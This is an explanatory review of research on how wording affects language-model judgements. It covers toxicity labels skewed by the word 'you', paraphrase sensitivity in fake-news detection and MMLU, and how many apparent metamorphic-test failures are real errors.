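People increasingly use general-purpose language models instead of specialised toxicity detectors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared such models' judgements with crowd workers' labels on up to 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word and 50.9% of those with at least four. The corresponding rates for a single human rater were 5.9% and 10.0%.

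Comments that say "you" might differ in other ways, so the researchers also edited some. They took clearly harmless replies from deep in discussion threads and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, paraphrase them:

| Version of the replies | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrased, keeping "you" | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Paraphrased in the third person | 18.1% | 22.2% |

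Ordinary paraphrase hardly changed the overall rate, although some individual verdicts may have changed in opposite directions. Removing "you" lowered the rate by about a third. Removing that word changes whom the writer is addressing, but it should not make a harmless comment more or less toxic, just as swapping one group's name for another in a neutral statement should not.

The error can distort research on online discussions. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, whereas it fell slightly, by 0.12 points, in the crowd's labels. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered increased the distortion.

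A model's verdict can change even when the wording doesn't. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label the same comments again in a later batch, 2.4% of its verdicts changed. A paraphrase test needs a baseline for how often verdicts change on identical text, especially if it counts a set of paraphrases as inconsistent after a single changed verdict.

### News, questions and doubtful synonyms

A model's overall error rate can stay the same even when rewording changes its verdicts on individual articles. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) gave three models 50 real celebrity news articles, first as published and then rewritten in a more serious news style. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 5 articles fake in each version, but the rewrite removed 3 of the original errors and introduced 3 new ones. GPT-5.2 made 11 errors on the originals and 16 on the rewrites, changing its verdict on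 9 articles. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 3. The sample is small, and some of the changes may be random variation.

Current language models have also proved sensitive to wording in tests on other tasks. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. This lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Changing the sentence structure while keeping the words lowered it by only 1.6 points. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

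But some of the synonyms were poor. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Maslow's theory does not go by that name, so a model could reasonably be less likely to choose it. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found much smaller effects with paraphrases. On its MMLU questions, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, the best of the nine models tested, fell from 56.7% to between 54.3% and 55.5%.

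A larger set of tests suggests roughly how often the test is at fault rather than the model. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports on about 560,000 checks of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 rules such as "a paraphrase should not change the output". On average, the models broke the rule in 18% of checks. In the underlying study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers examined 967 of the apparent failures by hand and judged only 62% to be real errors by the model. In other cases, the edit had changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. The checks covered several tasks besides classification, so the 62% can't be applied directly to the guard models' flip rates, but it suggests that some of those flips are not errors either.
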